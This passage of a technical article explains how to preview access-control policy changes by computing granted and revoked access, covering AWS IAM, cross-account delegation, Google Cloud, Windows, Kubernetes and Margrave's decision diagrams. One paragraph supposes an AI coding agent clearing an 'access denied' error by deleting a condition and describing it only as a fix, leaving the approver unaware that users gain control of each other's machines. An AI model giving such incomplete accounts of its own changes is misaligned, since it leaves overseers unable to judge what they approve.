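# Previewing access-control changes with effective-permission analysis

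## Why the text of a policy change does not show its effect

Effective-permission analysis previews a change to an access-control policy, the set of rules that determines which people and programs may do what with an organization's files, machines and data. It compares the rules before and after a proposed change and reports who would gain or lose which access, whereas an ordinary text comparison shows only which lines an editor added or deleted. Cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, offer tools for effective-permission analysis, and academic work on the problem goes back at least to 2005.

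*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a program that works out how the effects of two versions of a policy differ. In the paper's motivating example, a company finds sensitive information on a public web page and tells its administrator, who quickly edits the policy. Someone reloads the page and the information is gone. The reload confirms that a visitor can no longer read that one item, but not whether the edit also locked out staff who need the information or exposed something else.

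### How rules combine into a decision

A request is an attempt by a principal (a user, role, account or service) to perform an action, such as reading or deleting, on a resource. It also includes the circumstances of the attempt, such as the network address it comes from. In the AWS policy language, used for most of the examples here, a policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions by certain principals on certain resources, and may apply only under certain circumstances.

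AWS denies every request by default, except those from an account's root user, who has full access (AWS, 2025). Everyone else needs a statement that allows the request, and a single applicable deny statement overrides any number of allow statements. The order of the statements makes no difference, a rule that Backes, Bolignano and colleagues include in their formal account of the policy language, *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes two ways a request can therefore fail. A request is implicitly denied when no statement applies to it, and adding a suitable allow statement ends the denial. It is explicitly denied when a deny statement applies, and adding allow statements has no effect.

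These rules make the effect of each statement depend on all the others. A new allow statement changes nothing if another statement already allows the same requests, or if a deny statement covers them. Editing a deny statement can also grant access. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe a musician who keeps songs in cloud storage. At first, one statement in the policy allows anyone to read every file and another denies everyone that access, so nobody can read anything. The musician then rewrites the deny statement so that it no longer covers the .mp3 files in one folder and the .txt lyrics in another. Those files are now public, although the allow statement has not changed.

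### The access difference and its four possible results

The way out of this difficulty is to stop treating a policy as a text and to treat it as the set of requests it allows. For a policy P, that set is:

allowed(P) = { q : some statement in P allows request q, and no statement in P denies q }

When several policies apply to the same requests, the effective permissions are those that remain after combining all the policies.

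Let O be the set of requests allowed before a change and N the set allowed after it. Newly granted access is N − O, the requests in N but not in O. Revoked access is O − N. Together they make up the access difference. Removing the revoked requests from O and adding the newly granted ones gives N, so the access difference accounts for the whole change. It can be empty even when the two versions of the policy are worded very differently.

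Each of the two sets is either empty or not, which leaves four possible results.

| | Nothing revoked | Something revoked |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing newly granted** | Equivalent | Less permissive |
| **Something newly granted** | More permissive | Incomparable |

"More permissive" means that the new policy allows everything the old one allowed, and more. "Incomparable" means that the change grants some access and removes other access, such as an edit that moves a team's reading rights from one folder to another. Zelkova, the AWS analysis program that Backes and colleagues built, returns these four answers when it compares policies. A newer AWS toolkit for Cedar, an open-source policy language, returns the same four.

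AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of a change that looks equivalent but is less permissive. A photo-sharing application has one rule, which lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file that is not private. A developer splits the rule into three for readability. The first lets owners view and comment on their own photos, the second lets anyone view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids everyone from viewing or commenting on private files. Each new rule restates part of the old one, but the prohibition overrides both permissions, so owners can no longer view or comment on their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the second rule fixes this, because the exception then limits only that rule.

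A check that looks only for new access would pass the photo change, because N − O is empty. Whether that matters depends on which errors the reviewer is worried about. Fisler and colleagues declined to rank either gained or lost access as worse, because changing a denial to a permission may leak data, while some edits are meant to publish information and do harm if they withhold it.

Vatsa and colleagues compared original AWS policies with altered copies in 546 pairs. The copy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48, incomparable in 44 and equivalent in 126, while the other 26 comparisons timed out. A systematic procedure generated the copies from 41 policies taken from user forums, so the proportions are weak evidence of what administrators do in practice. They do show that a change in text without a change in effect is not a rare exception, since it occurred in nearly a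 quarter of the pairs.

People find such cases hard to recognize. The same researchers gave 41 graduate students and software engineers, who rated their own AWS experience as moderate, two policies that were worded differently but allowed exactly the same requests. They asked the participants to list any paths that had become accessible or inaccessible. Working from the policy text, only 18 recognized that the change added no access, and only 16 recognized that it removed none. This result comes from a single pair of policies, and professional cloud administrators might do better.

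The four labels do not measure how far apart two policies are. A change that opens one file and a change that opens every file are both "more permissive". *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, proposes counting the requests in each of the two difference sets to compare degrees of permissiveness. A reviewer still cannot tell from a count which access is affected, so someone has to describe the requests in the sets.

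### A deletion that grants access

In 2023 AWS published a short example in which the text shrinks and the access grows. It appears in AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the announcement of a feature that compares two policies in IAM, the AWS system for managing permissions. The policy concerns EC2, the service through which customers rent virtual machines, which AWS calls instances. Customers can attach labels, or tags, to an instance, and here each instance has a tag called Owner. In simplified notation, the old policy is:

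```
allow   start, stop
on      any instance
if      the instance's Owner tag = the requesting user's name
```

The new policy is:

```
allow   start, stop
on      any instance
```

In the policy language, the condition is a string comparison between the instance's tag and a variable that stands for the user's name, as the full version in AWS's *Amazon EC2* documentation shows. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions shows only a deletion, so a reader who looks for new access in added text would not find it.

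Suppose the policy applies to two users, Alice and Bob, and the account has three instances, one tagged with Alice's name, one with Bob's and one with no Owner tag. Each user can try to start or stop each instance, which makes twelve possible requests. Under the old policy, four of them succeed, because Alice and Bob can each start and stop only their own instance. Neither can start or stop the untagged instance, because the condition fails when the tag is missing. Under the new policy, all twelve requests succeed unless another policy denies them. N − O therefore contains eight requests and O − N is empty, so the new policy is more permissive. In an account with hundreds of users and thousands of instances, the same deletion would let every user who has the policy stop every instance, including those that run the company's website.

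AWS's check returns FAIL for this pair because it found new access. Deleting a condition from a deny statement would instead reduce access, since the denial would then cover more requests. A reader needs to know whether the deleted lines came from an allow or a deny statement to tell what effect the deletion has.

### Whether one request succeeds, who has access, and what a change alters

People use tools for examining permissions to answer several different questions, and they can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. Google Cloud has a separate tool for each question.

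Google Cloud's Policy Troubleshooter checks a single request. According to *Access-related troubleshooters*, in Google Cloud's documentation, the user supplies a principal, a resource and a permission, and the tool reports whether access is possible and which policies are responsible. For the EC2 example, the question would be "Can Alice stop Bob's instance?" The tool determines whether that one request belongs to the allowed set.

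Policy Analyzer shows who has access now. People typically use it to find which datasets a given user may read, or who has any access to a given account. The answer describes all or part of what is allowed, and working that out from the policy text is again harder than it seems. In another task of the study by Vatsa and colleagues, 41 participants looked at a policy with several restrictive statements and one broad statement that opened all storage. Sixteen failed to list everything the policy allowed.

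Finally, Policy Simulator previews the effect of a change before anyone commits to it. AWS offers a narrower version in its policy editor. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that a user can press a button to compare the edited policy with the existing one and see which statement grants new access. Only this last kind of tool shows the access difference directly. A list of current access describes O but not N. A full list for the proposed policy would describe N, but it would mix the eight new requests of the EC2 example with the four old ones, and the reviewer would have to subtract the old ones.

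### Why sample requests cannot settle what a change alters

Trying sample requests under the old and new policies proves that a change has an effect if any outcome differs. If every outcome is the same, the change could still grant new access for an untested request, so the test proves that the change grants nothing new only if it covers every possible request.

With Alice, Bob and three instances, there are only twelve possible requests to check. Real systems have far more. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) count more than 20,000 distinct actions across more than 400 AWS services, and each action combines with principals, resource names and circumstances. A condition on an IPv4 address alone can distinguish over four billion values. Backes and colleagues report that users who tried to enumerate all possible requests soon found it intractable.

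Testing random requests is unlikely to catch a narrow change. If an edit alters the outcome of one request in a million, a tester who draws 10,000 has about a 99 percent chance of missing it. Testers more often choose requests by hand, so the sample reflects the cases they already have in mind. For the EC2 change, a tester would naturally check whether Alice can still start her own instance and whether she is still unable to delete it, but both tests give the same result before and after the change.

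A sensible set of tests can miss a policy change that opens a message queue to the world, as in a case from Backes and colleagues. The old policy lets anyone send a message to the queue if it comes from one named source. An editor adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition. The new condition checks the source only if the request states one, although the prefix sounds stricter. Both versions accept a message from the right source and refuse one from a wrong source. But the old version refuses a message that states no source, and the new version accepts it. A tester would find this only by thinking to leave the field out, and someone who thought of that would probably not have added the prefix.

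Another weakness of testing, which Fisler and colleagues mention, is that someone must supply the correct answer for every test. Comparing two versions of a policy removes part of this work, because any answer that differs from the old policy's counts as a change, but a person still has to judge whether the change is welcome. The coverage problem also remains. Tools that overcome it translate both policies into logical formulas and reason about all requests at once.

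### Approving a change that someone else wrote

The author of a change knows what it was meant to do, but an approver often has only the text and the author's description. According to AWS's 2023 announcement, many of its customers have people review developers' policies before they take effect, and this can be slow enough to delay releases. AI agents now write such changes too. AWS describes a setup in which a coding assistant meets an "access denied" error, uses an analysis tool to propose a policy fix, and applies it once the user approves. An agent asked why Alice cannot start a machine could remove the error by deleting the Owner condition, and could truthfully describe the edit as a fix for Alice's problem. A model's fluent account of a policy is not good evidence of its effect either. When Vatsa and colleagues had reasoning models predict the outcomes of 20 requests per policy, half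 allowed and half denied, the models were right 59 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best of them, Grok 3, dates from early 2025, and current models may well do better. Still, a person answering the agent's approval prompt needs to know that Alice and Bob would gain control of each other's machines, and that information is not in the deleted line or the agent's stated purpose.

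## Collecting every rule that decides access

Comparing the two EC2 policies gives the right answer only if no other policy affects Alice's and Bob's requests. In AWS, at least six kinds of policy can affect one request, and different teams or even different companies may control them. A tool can therefore compare two versions of one policy correctly and still misstate who gains or loses access.

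A permissions boundary is a policy that limits what a user can receive from other policies and grants nothing itself. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that covers only file storage, monitoring and virtual machines. An administrator then gives her a policy that allows her to create new users. A tool that read only this policy would report newly granted access, but her access has not changed. She still cannot create users because that action belongs to IAM, which her boundary leaves out.

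Suppose the administrator later widens the boundary to include IAM. The policy that the old boundary blocked then takes effect, and Shirley can create users. The edit may look harmless to a reviewer because a boundary grants nothing by itself.

A comparison can also show access as revoked when nobody has lost it. In an example from AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, a user named Carlos has full control of a bucket, a container for files in the S3 storage service. A statement in his own policy grants this control, and so does one in the bucket's policy. Within one account, either is enough. If an administrator deleted the statement from Carlos's policy to lock him out, a comparison of that document would show the access as removed, but Carlos could still read and delete every file.

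### The policies that affect one AWS request

AWS lists the following kinds of policy in its account of how it evaluates requests:

- Identity-based policies set out what a user or role may do. A user's identity-based policies include those of every group the user belongs to.
- Resource-based policies belong to a resource, such as a bucket, and set out who may use it.
- Permissions boundaries cap what identity-based policies can grant to one user or role.
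- Service control policies cap what the users and roles in an organization's accounts may do.
- Resource control policies cap what principals may do with an organization's resources.
- Session policies narrow the permissions of one temporary session.

The way these combine depends on the principal. For a user and a resource in the same account, and for most services, AWS allows a request if it meets three conditions:

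1. No applicable policy of any kind explicitly denies it.
2. The organization-wide limits, if there are any, allow it.
3. Either the resource's policy allows it for that user, or the user's identity-based policies and boundary both allow it.

The "both" in the last condition stops Shirley, and the "either" preserves Carlos's access. AWS illustrates a less obvious consequence of the same condition with an employee named Nikhil. His boundary does not mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys, and it explicitly denies him access to a bucket of logs. If someone edits a secret's policy to let Nikhil read it, he can, because the boundary denies that access only implicitly. The explicit denial still prevents him from writing logs, even if someone edits the bucket's policy to allow it. An analysis must therefore distinguish implicit from explicit denials.

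The rules differ for AWS roles, which are identities that people or programs take on for a session. A resource's policy can name either the role or one session. A boundary that omits an action blocks that action if the policy names the role, but not if the policy names the session, so two statements that seem to grant access to the same principal can have different effects.

### Limits on a whole organization

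Large customers spread their work over many AWS accounts, each with its own users and resources, and join the accounts in an organization. The organization is a tree with a root at the top, organizational units below it, and accounts inside the units. Administrators can attach service control policies (SCPs) at every level. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an account keeps a permission only if an SCP allows it at each level from the root down to the account and no SCP on that path denies it.

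In one of AWS's examples, the policies at the root allow everything except S3, and the policy on a unit for testing allows only S3. An account in that unit cannot use any service, though either set of limits alone would leave it at least one.

An account's position in the tree is therefore also an input. Moving an account to another unit can change what its users may do, even if nobody edits a policy. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* recommends testing a new limit by moving accounts a few at a time into a unit that has it. The page also warns against removing the default allow-everything policy without replacing it, because every action from the member accounts would then fail.

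Service control policies do not restrict the organization's management account, service-linked roles (which AWS services use to act in a customer's account), or users from outside the organization. If a bucket's policy admits users from another company, a service control policy on the account that owns the bucket does not stop them, and an analysis that applied it to every request for the bucket would miss their access. Resource control policies put the limit on the resource instead, but they cover only some AWS services, according to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*.

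### When the principal and the resource are in different accounts

Within one account, a grant on either the user or the resource is usually enough. Across accounts, AWS requires both. It evaluates the request in the principal's account and again in the resource's account, and allows it only if both evaluations allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls these the trusted account and the trusting account, respectively.

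*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) uses three cases to show why access decisions are hard to analyze. A role named Ace in account 111 sends a request to read a file in a bucket named Photo, which belongs to account 222.

In case A, Photo's policy lets account 111 read files, but Ace has no policy. AWS denies the request because a grant to an account goes to its administrator, who has not passed the access on to Ace.

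In case B, Ace has a policy that allows reading from Photo, but the bucket has no policy. AWS denies the request again because the administrator of account 111 cannot pass on access that the account does not have.

Case C combines Ace's policy from case B with Photo's policy from case A, and AWS allows the request. Photo's policy gives access to account 111 without mentioning Ace, and the account's administrator delegates that access to Ace. The owner of a bucket can therefore share it with another company without knowing the names of that company's users and roles.

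Zelkova turns one policy at a time into a logical formula and can determine whether each of the two policies allows a request from Ace. The first two columns below show its answers, and the third shows the answer for a request from account 111 itself.

| Case | Ace's policy allows Ace | Photo's policy allows Ace | Photo's policy allows account 111 | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | Denied |
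| B | Yes | No | No | Denied |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

The first two answers are the same in cases B and C, but AWS's decisions differ, so no rule that combines only those two answers can be right in both cases. If the rule requires both answers to be yes, the analysis misses Ace's access in case C and is therefore unsound. If the rule requires only a yes for Ace's policy, the analysis reports access in case B that does not exist. The answer in the third column distinguishes the two cases, and the analysis has to evaluate Photo's policy a second time, with a different principal, to get it.

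The paper's Algorithm 1, a simplified extract of the logic in AWS's authorization engine, does this. In plain notation:

```
if Photo's policy explicitly denies account 111,
   or Photo's policy explicitly denies Ace,
   or Ace's policy explicitly denies Ace:
       deny the request

delegated = Photo's policy allows account 111
trusting  = Photo's policy allows Ace
trusted   = Ace's policy allows Ace

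allow the request if trusted and (trusting or delegated)
```

Ace always needs a policy of its own, so "trusted" must be true. It is false in case A. Photo's policy must also allow Ace, either by name ("trusting") or through the account ("delegated"), and both of these are false in case B. Case C meets both requirements because "trusted" and "delegated" are true.

The first test looks only for explicit denials, so the algorithm needs one of three results from each policy: allow, implicit denial or explicit denial.

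Delegation also makes the access difference depend on policies other than the one being edited. Case B becomes case C when the owner of Photo adds a statement that names account 111. Ace gains access, and so does every other role in account 111 whose policy already covers Photo, including any role allowed to read all buckets. The owner of Photo usually cannot see those policies. Case A becomes case C when the administrator of account 111 writes a policy for Ace, without any change in account 222.

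### A model of the complete decision

Barnett and colleagues built a program, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that analyzes all the policies together. They found the AWS engine's code too detailed to translate directly into logic, because it was written for speed and handles about a billion decisions a second. The public documentation was too general to match against the code. They therefore designed a small language that describes the order in which the engine consults policies and how it combines the results. Each line written in this language corresponds to a line of the engine's code. The program calls Zelkova for each policy, and it handles delegation, including longer chains, by making separate calls with different principals. The result is one formula that is true for exactly the requests AWS would allow.

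To test the model, the researchers generated about 1,500 cases, each consisting of a request and a set of policies. The cases covered every combination of policy types and of whether each policy allows, implicitly denies or explicitly denies the possible principals. The researchers ran them through the model, the engine and a program they wrote from the public documentation. The model and the engine agreed in every case. The program gave wrong results for two kinds of case, and AWS changed the documentation as a result.

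One of the two gaps concerned deny statements that apply to everyone except certain principals. If an excepted principal has a permissions boundary, the statement denies that principal anyway, even though a careful reader of the policy would conclude that the principal is exempt. AWS's page on boundaries now warns customers not to combine these statements with boundaries.

The full agreement is good evidence that the model combines policies correctly. It is little evidence of how the model handles unusual wording within a single policy, because the researchers deliberately left such wording out and relied on earlier testing of Zelkova. The engine's code is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

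On a random sample of one million analysis requests, the median response time was 182 milliseconds, and 99 percent of the answers arrived within 349 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a preview that runs while someone waits. Reading more policies added little time compared with an older method, in which an Amazon security tool used its own special-purpose code to merge several policies into one for Zelkova. On 3,819 of that tool's requests, the two methods gave identical results, and the new one took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The tool's developers switched to the new method anyway, because AWS had tested it against the engine and it could handle more types of policy.

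The paper describes three uses inside Amazon, including the security tool, which regularly looks for every principal with access to highly sensitive data, such as payment and health records. Another tool predicts whether an automated setup will succeed. Some AWS services create resources in a new customer's account, where a policy may block them, so one such service first checks that every action it needs will be allowed.

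The tool's remaining use is to preview changes to an organization's service control policies, which can affect every principal in many accounts at once. Before a change takes effect, the tool checks that the change neither allows access that nobody should have nor removes permissions that applications need to run. It checks only access that someone has already classed as forbidden or necessary.

In June 2025, AWS (2025) gave customers a comparable analysis of current access by extending IAM Access Analyzer to list all of an organization's users and roles that can access selected buckets and databases. The analysis considers identity-based and resource-based policies, boundaries and both kinds of organization-wide limit. It supports up to 70,000 users and roles per organization (AWS, *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*). The analyzer scans once a day and reports only existing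 access, so customers can't see the effect of a change until after they make it.

AWS also has a simulator that lets customers try a new policy on chosen requests before attaching it, but this tool reads fewer inputs. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* explains that the simulator leaves out resource control policies, service control policies with conditions, and the resource-based policies that apply to roles. The simulator also cannot simulate cross-account requests, so it cannot reproduce any of the three Ace cases. If the tester leaves the value for a condition empty, the simulator ignores that value, and the result may be unreliable. This matters because the change to the message queue described earlier shows up only in a request that leaves a value out.

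### Inputs in Google Cloud, Windows and Kubernetes

In Google Cloud, an organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources. Google Cloud's *Policy types* explains that allow and deny policies at any level also apply to everything below it. Principal access boundary policies restrict which resources a principal is eligible to use. A request succeeds if any relevant boundary includes the resource, no deny policy blocks the request, and an allow policy grants it.

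In an example from Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies*, a user named Raha has an organization-wide role that includes permission to create service accounts, which are identities for programs. A deny policy on one project stops Raha from creating them there. Someone who read only the organization's policy would overestimate what Raha can do in that project.

Policy Analyzer, Google's tool for listing current access, reads only allow policies, so it reports a permission even where a deny policy blocks it, according to Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview*. It can also miss access. If the user analyzes only a single project, the results leave out access granted by the folders and organization above it. When the tool expands a group into individual people, it stops at 1,000 members.

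Policy Simulator, which previews changes, reports missing inputs more explicitly. It includes the allow policies above and below the one that would change. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, if the person running the tool lacks permission to read a role, a policy or a group's membership, the tool marks the result as "unknown" or the access as "potentially" gained or revoked, and gives the reason.

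Windows computes effective access for one file or folder at a time. It finds all the groups to which a user belongs and includes the permissions that the file or folder inherits from the folders above it. It can also preview a change in group membership. Microsoft's *Understand effective permissions* describes checking what a user could do as a member of the IT and Managers groups, without adding the user to either. A denial overrides a permission at the same level, but, unlike in AWS or Google Cloud, a permission on a subfolder can override a denial on the folder above. An analysis therefore has to record the level of each rule to determine which one takes precedence.

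Microsoft's *Use the effective access feature* calls the result an approximation because permissions can depend on how the user signs in. The same person may have different access at the keyboard than over the network, and Windows cannot predict which sign-in method they will use. Microsoft's *How Effective Permissions Are Determined*, which covers Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, lists further omissions in the older version of the feature. It left out shared-folder permissions, which can block access that the file's own permissions allow. For files on another computer, it also left out the groups defined on that computer.

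Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software on a cluster of machines, has simpler rules. A role lists permissions, and a binding grants the role to users, groups or programs. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that roles can only add permissions, since there are no deny rules. The binding also determines where in the cluster the role applies. Two bindings in the documentation refer to the same role, which allows reading secrets. One lets a user named Dave read them in the "development" section of the cluster, and the other lets everyone in the "manager" group read them throughout the cluster.

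Some Kubernetes roles also include rules from other roles. In the documentation's example, a monitoring role automatically includes the rules of every role with a certain label. If someone creates a new role with that label, everyone who holds the monitoring role gains the new role's permissions. A text comparison would show only a new role that no binding mentions, so the change would appear to have no effect. Access can also grow without an edit to any role, because a wildcard rule that covers all resources also covers resource types added later.

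An incomplete answer is easier to use in Kubernetes because Kubernetes has no deny rules. When part of a cluster's authorization system cannot supply its rules, Kubernetes marks the list of a user's permissions as incomplete. According to Kubernetes' *SubjectRulesReviewStatus*, every permission on the list is still safe to rely on, because no missing rule could take it away. In AWS, Google Cloud or Windows, a missing deny rule could take away a permission on the list.

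### Checking the inputs

Sometimes an input is unavailable, for instance because it belongs to another company. Leaving it out amounts to guessing its contents, and the safe guess depends on what the input does. To avoid missing newly granted access, an analysis should assume that an unreadable limit blocks nothing and that the other half of a cross-account grant exists. IAM Access Analyzer in effect makes the second assumption when it reports an outside account's access without examining that account's users and roles. The analysis should also assume that an unreadable policy that could grant the access by itself does not do so, because treating the access as already present would hide a new grant. All three assumptions can cause false alarms.

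The checklist below gives the main error that follows if an analysis ignores each input.

| Input | Error if the analysis leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Group membership | A change to a group's policy seems to affect nobody, or too few people |
| Identity-based policies | An edit to a boundary seems harmless although it activates a dormant grant |
| Resource-based policies | The analysis reports revoked access that the resource's own policy still grants |
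| Accounts of the principal and the resource | The analysis accepts one grant where AWS requires two, or requires two where one is enough |
| Delegation through an account | The analysis misses access such as Ace's in case C |
| Permissions boundaries and session policies | The analysis reports new access that a limit blocks |
| Organization-wide limits and each account's place in the tree | The analysis reports access that the organization blocks, and overlooks the effect of moving an account |
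| Exemptions from those limits | The analysis misses access by outsiders or by the management account |
| Policies inherited from folders, projects or the organization | The analysis misses access that comes from above, or reports access that a higher denial blocks |
| Difference between implicit and explicit denial | The analysis predicts wrongly whether a new grant will work |
| Role bindings and combined roles | The analysis shows what a role permits but not who gains it or where |
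| Type of sign-in, time and other circumstances | The analysis gives one answer for a user whose access varies |
| Separate controls, such as permissions on shared folders | The analysis reports access that those controls block, or misses access that they grant |
| Recent policy updates | The analysis compares the change with permissions that are no longer in force |

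## Listing every decision that changes, with decision diagrams

A common way to check a policy formally is to state a property it must have, such as "no student can assign a final grade", and have a program look for violations. Someone has to think of each property first, and few organizations have a complete list. Margrave can check properties, but Fisler and colleagues also designed it to work without them, using what they call change-impact analysis. It compares the old and new versions of a policy and finds every request whose outcome differs. A person then judges which differences are mistakes.

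Margrave reads XACML, a standard language for access-control policies. XACML describes a request by its attributes, such as the role "faculty", the action "assign" and the resource "grades". Each rule permits or denies requests that have certain attributes. If no rule covers a request, the outcome is "not applicable". When rules conflict, AWS always denies the request, but an XACML policy's author can choose whether a denial, a permission or the first applicable rule takes precedence.

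### How a decision diagram represents a policy

Each attribute value that a policy mentions can be present in a request or absent from it. A policy that mentions 50 values therefore distinguishes up to 2^50 requests, or about a quadrillion, which is too many to test one by one.

Margrave instead turns each policy into a multi-terminal binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, with one question for each attribute value, such as "Is the role faculty?". The answers for a request lead from the top of the diagram to an endpoint, or terminal, that gives the decision.

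A flow chart that put every question on every path would be as large as the list of requests. Margrave keeps the diagram small by storing identical parts once, so that several paths can lead into the same part. It also drops a question wherever both answers lead to the same place. Because the questions come in the same order on every path, two policies have the same diagram exactly when they give the same outcome for every request.

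Suppose a policy lets faculty members assign grades, and a new version extends this to teaching assistants (TAs). With the questions in the order faculty, TA, assign, the diagrams are:

```
Old policy
  faculty?   yes: go to assign?    no: not applicable
  assign?    yes: permit           no: not applicable

New policy
  faculty?   yes: go to assign?    no: go to TA?
  TA?        yes: go to assign?    no: not applicable
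  assign?    yes: permit           no: not applicable
```

The old diagram has no question about TAs because the answer would make no difference. In the new diagram, two paths lead to the question about assigning.

For longer policies, Margrave builds a small diagram for each rule and joins them. If the first applicable rule decides, Margrave replaces the "not applicable" terminal of the first rule's diagram with the diagram for the remaining rules. If any permission overrides denials, Margrave also has to check the remaining rules after a denial, because a later one may still permit the request. *The Soundness and Completeness of Margrave* (Greenberg, Marks and colleagues, 2005) proves that the finished diagram gives the same outcome as the policy for every request, within the part of XACML that Margrave supports. The proof covers the method, but not the program's code or the well-understood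 steps that keep the diagram small.

### Comparing two diagrams

An operation called Apply combines two diagrams by going through both at once from the top. Let [a; F0, F1] stand for a diagram that begins with question a, continues with F0 if the answer is no, and continues with F1 if it is yes. Then Apply follows these rules:

```
Both diagrams begin with question a:
  Apply([a; F0, F1], [a; G0, G1]) = [a; Apply(F0, G0), Apply(F1, G1)]

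Question a comes before any question in G:
  Apply([a; F0, F1], G) = [a; Apply(F0, G), Apply(F1, G)]

Both diagrams have reached an outcome:
  Apply(x, y) = "x to y"
```

The middle rule also works with the two diagrams swapped. In the TA example, both diagrams begin with the question about faculty. If the answer is yes, both continue to the question about assigning and reach the same outcome. If the answer is no, the old diagram has already reached "not applicable", while the new one continues to the question about TAs. Apply keeps the old outcome and follows only the new diagram. For a TA who wants to assign grades, it reaches "not applicable to permit". No other path ends in a change, so the only difference in access is that TAs who are not faculty members can now assign grades.

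Each question in the combined diagram corresponds to a pair of positions, one in each original diagram. The number of nodes (questions and terminals) in the combined diagram is therefore at most the product of the two original node counts, and it is usually far smaller.

Margrave has a fourth outcome, "excluded by constraint", for requests that cannot occur in practice. Four possible old outcomes and four possible new ones make sixteen ordered pairs, and the comparison diagram has a terminal for each. Seven of the pairs involve an exclusion. The other nine have these meanings:

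| Old outcome | New outcome: permit | New outcome: deny | New outcome: not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | No change | Revoked access | Revoked access |
| **Deny** | Newly granted access | No change | Still refused |
| **Not applicable** | Newly granted access | Still refused | No change |

The manual for Margrave's second version (Brown University, 2005) does not count a move from "not applicable" to "deny" as a real change, because the system refuses the request either way. This is safe only if no other policy applies. Otherwise, the two outcomes can differ, as AWS's implicit and explicit denials do.

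Keeping the sixteen pairs separate lets someone checking a policy change look at grants or revocations alone. Margrave does not rank either as worse. *Margrave* (Dougherty, 2012) gives an example from an academic conference management system in which both occur. The old policy lets reviewers submit a review of any paper with which they have no conflict of interest. The new policy lets them review any paper assigned to them. Reviewers without a conflict lose access to papers not assigned to them, which is probably the point of the edit. Reviewers with a conflict gain access if someone assigns them the paper anyway. Whether that ever happens depends on how the organizers assign papers, which the policy does not cover.

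### Finding a mistake in a grading policy

Fisler and colleagues demonstrate the comparison on a university grading policy loosely based on Brown's. The university keeps internal and external grades. In Pol3, one version of the policy, faculty members can assign and view both kinds, and students can receive only external grades. The university then wants to add TAs, who should handle only internal grades. A careless policy author gives TAs the same rights as faculty members, which produces Pol4.

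The comparison of Pol3 with Pol4 prints eight lines. One of them is:

```
12345678
01101001   N->P
```

The top row numbers the columns, and each column stands for one attribute value:

| Column | Attribute value | In this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role: faculty | 0 |
| 2 | Role: student | 1 |
| 3 | Resource: external grades | 1 |
| 4 | Resource: internal grades | 0 |
| 5 | Action: assign | 1 |
| 6 | Action: view | 0 |
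| 7 | Action: receive | 0 |
| 8 | Role: TA | 1 |

A 1 means the request has the attribute value, and a 0 means it does not. "N->P" means the outcome changes from "not applicable" to "permit". In words, a student who is also a TA can now assign external grades.

The eight lines cover every combination of three choices: whether the TA is a student, whether the grades are internal or external, and whether the action is to assign or to view. Four of the lines involve external grades. Anyone who knows that TAs should handle only internal grades can see that something is wrong, even if nobody has written this rule down as a property. After the author corrects the policy, the comparison with Pol3 shows only changes that involve TAs and internal grades.

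The output is short because it omits requests whose decision stays the same. Eight columns allow 256 combinations of 0 and 1, but only 36 of them describe a request with one action, one resource and a possible set of roles. Of those 36 requests, both versions permit 10 and neither permits 18, so the reviewer sees only the remaining eight.

A later edit in the same example, which lets relatives of faculty members take courses and receive external grades, is harder to judge. All the resulting changes involve receiving grades, as intended, but some apply to people who are both faculty members and relatives of faculty members. A professor married to another professor could then both assign and receive grades. The output includes this combination of roles but doesn't mark it as a problem. Fisler and colleagues write only that such output would "hopefully" lead a maintainer to think of the married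 professors, and they did not test this with users.

A reviewer who knows what an edit should not affect can check this directly with Margrave. Brown University's *The impact of adding TAs* includes a short query that tests whether any changed request involves external grades. A property of the change like this one is often easier to state than a property of the policy. Someone adding TAs may not know every rule about external grades, but does know that the edit should not affect them.

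### Ruling out requests that cannot occur

The reduction from 256 combinations to 36 depends on environment constraints, which specify which requests can occur. XACML needs them because one request can contain several values for the same attribute. When Fisler and colleagues first checked the grading policy, Margrave showed that a student could receive an external grade and assign one in a single request. One rule permitted receiving and no rule covered assigning, so the combined request was permitted. A policy writer can add rules against such requests or, if the surrounding software never produces them, give Margrave the constraint that each request has exactly one action.

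Another constraint in the example is that nobody is both a faculty member and a student. Margrave keeps the requests that a constraint rules out and gives them the outcome "excluded by constraint", which keeps them separate in later steps from requests that the policy permits or refuses.

If a constraint is false, the analysis misses real access. Fisler and colleagues handle the case of the married professors by adding a constraint that nobody is both a faculty member and a relative of one. This removes the problem from the analysis, but two professors can still marry. The university therefore has to make sure its system never gives one person both roles, and the researchers note that such decisions belong to the organization's managers.

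The constraint that a request has exactly one action also requires a complete list of actions. Margrave takes the list from the policies and assumes that no other values exist (a closed-world assumption). Margrave's second version added a value, OTHER, for anything that the policies do not name. But OTHER can stand for several values at once, so the one-action constraint excludes it. If a new rule permitted TAs to perform every action, the comparison would show the effect on assigning, viewing and receiving, but it would omit deleting grades if neither version of the policy named that action.

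The user must load both versions of a policy together. Pol3 doesn't mention TAs, so a diagram that Margrave built from Pol3 alone would have no column for them.

### Speed on a working system's policy

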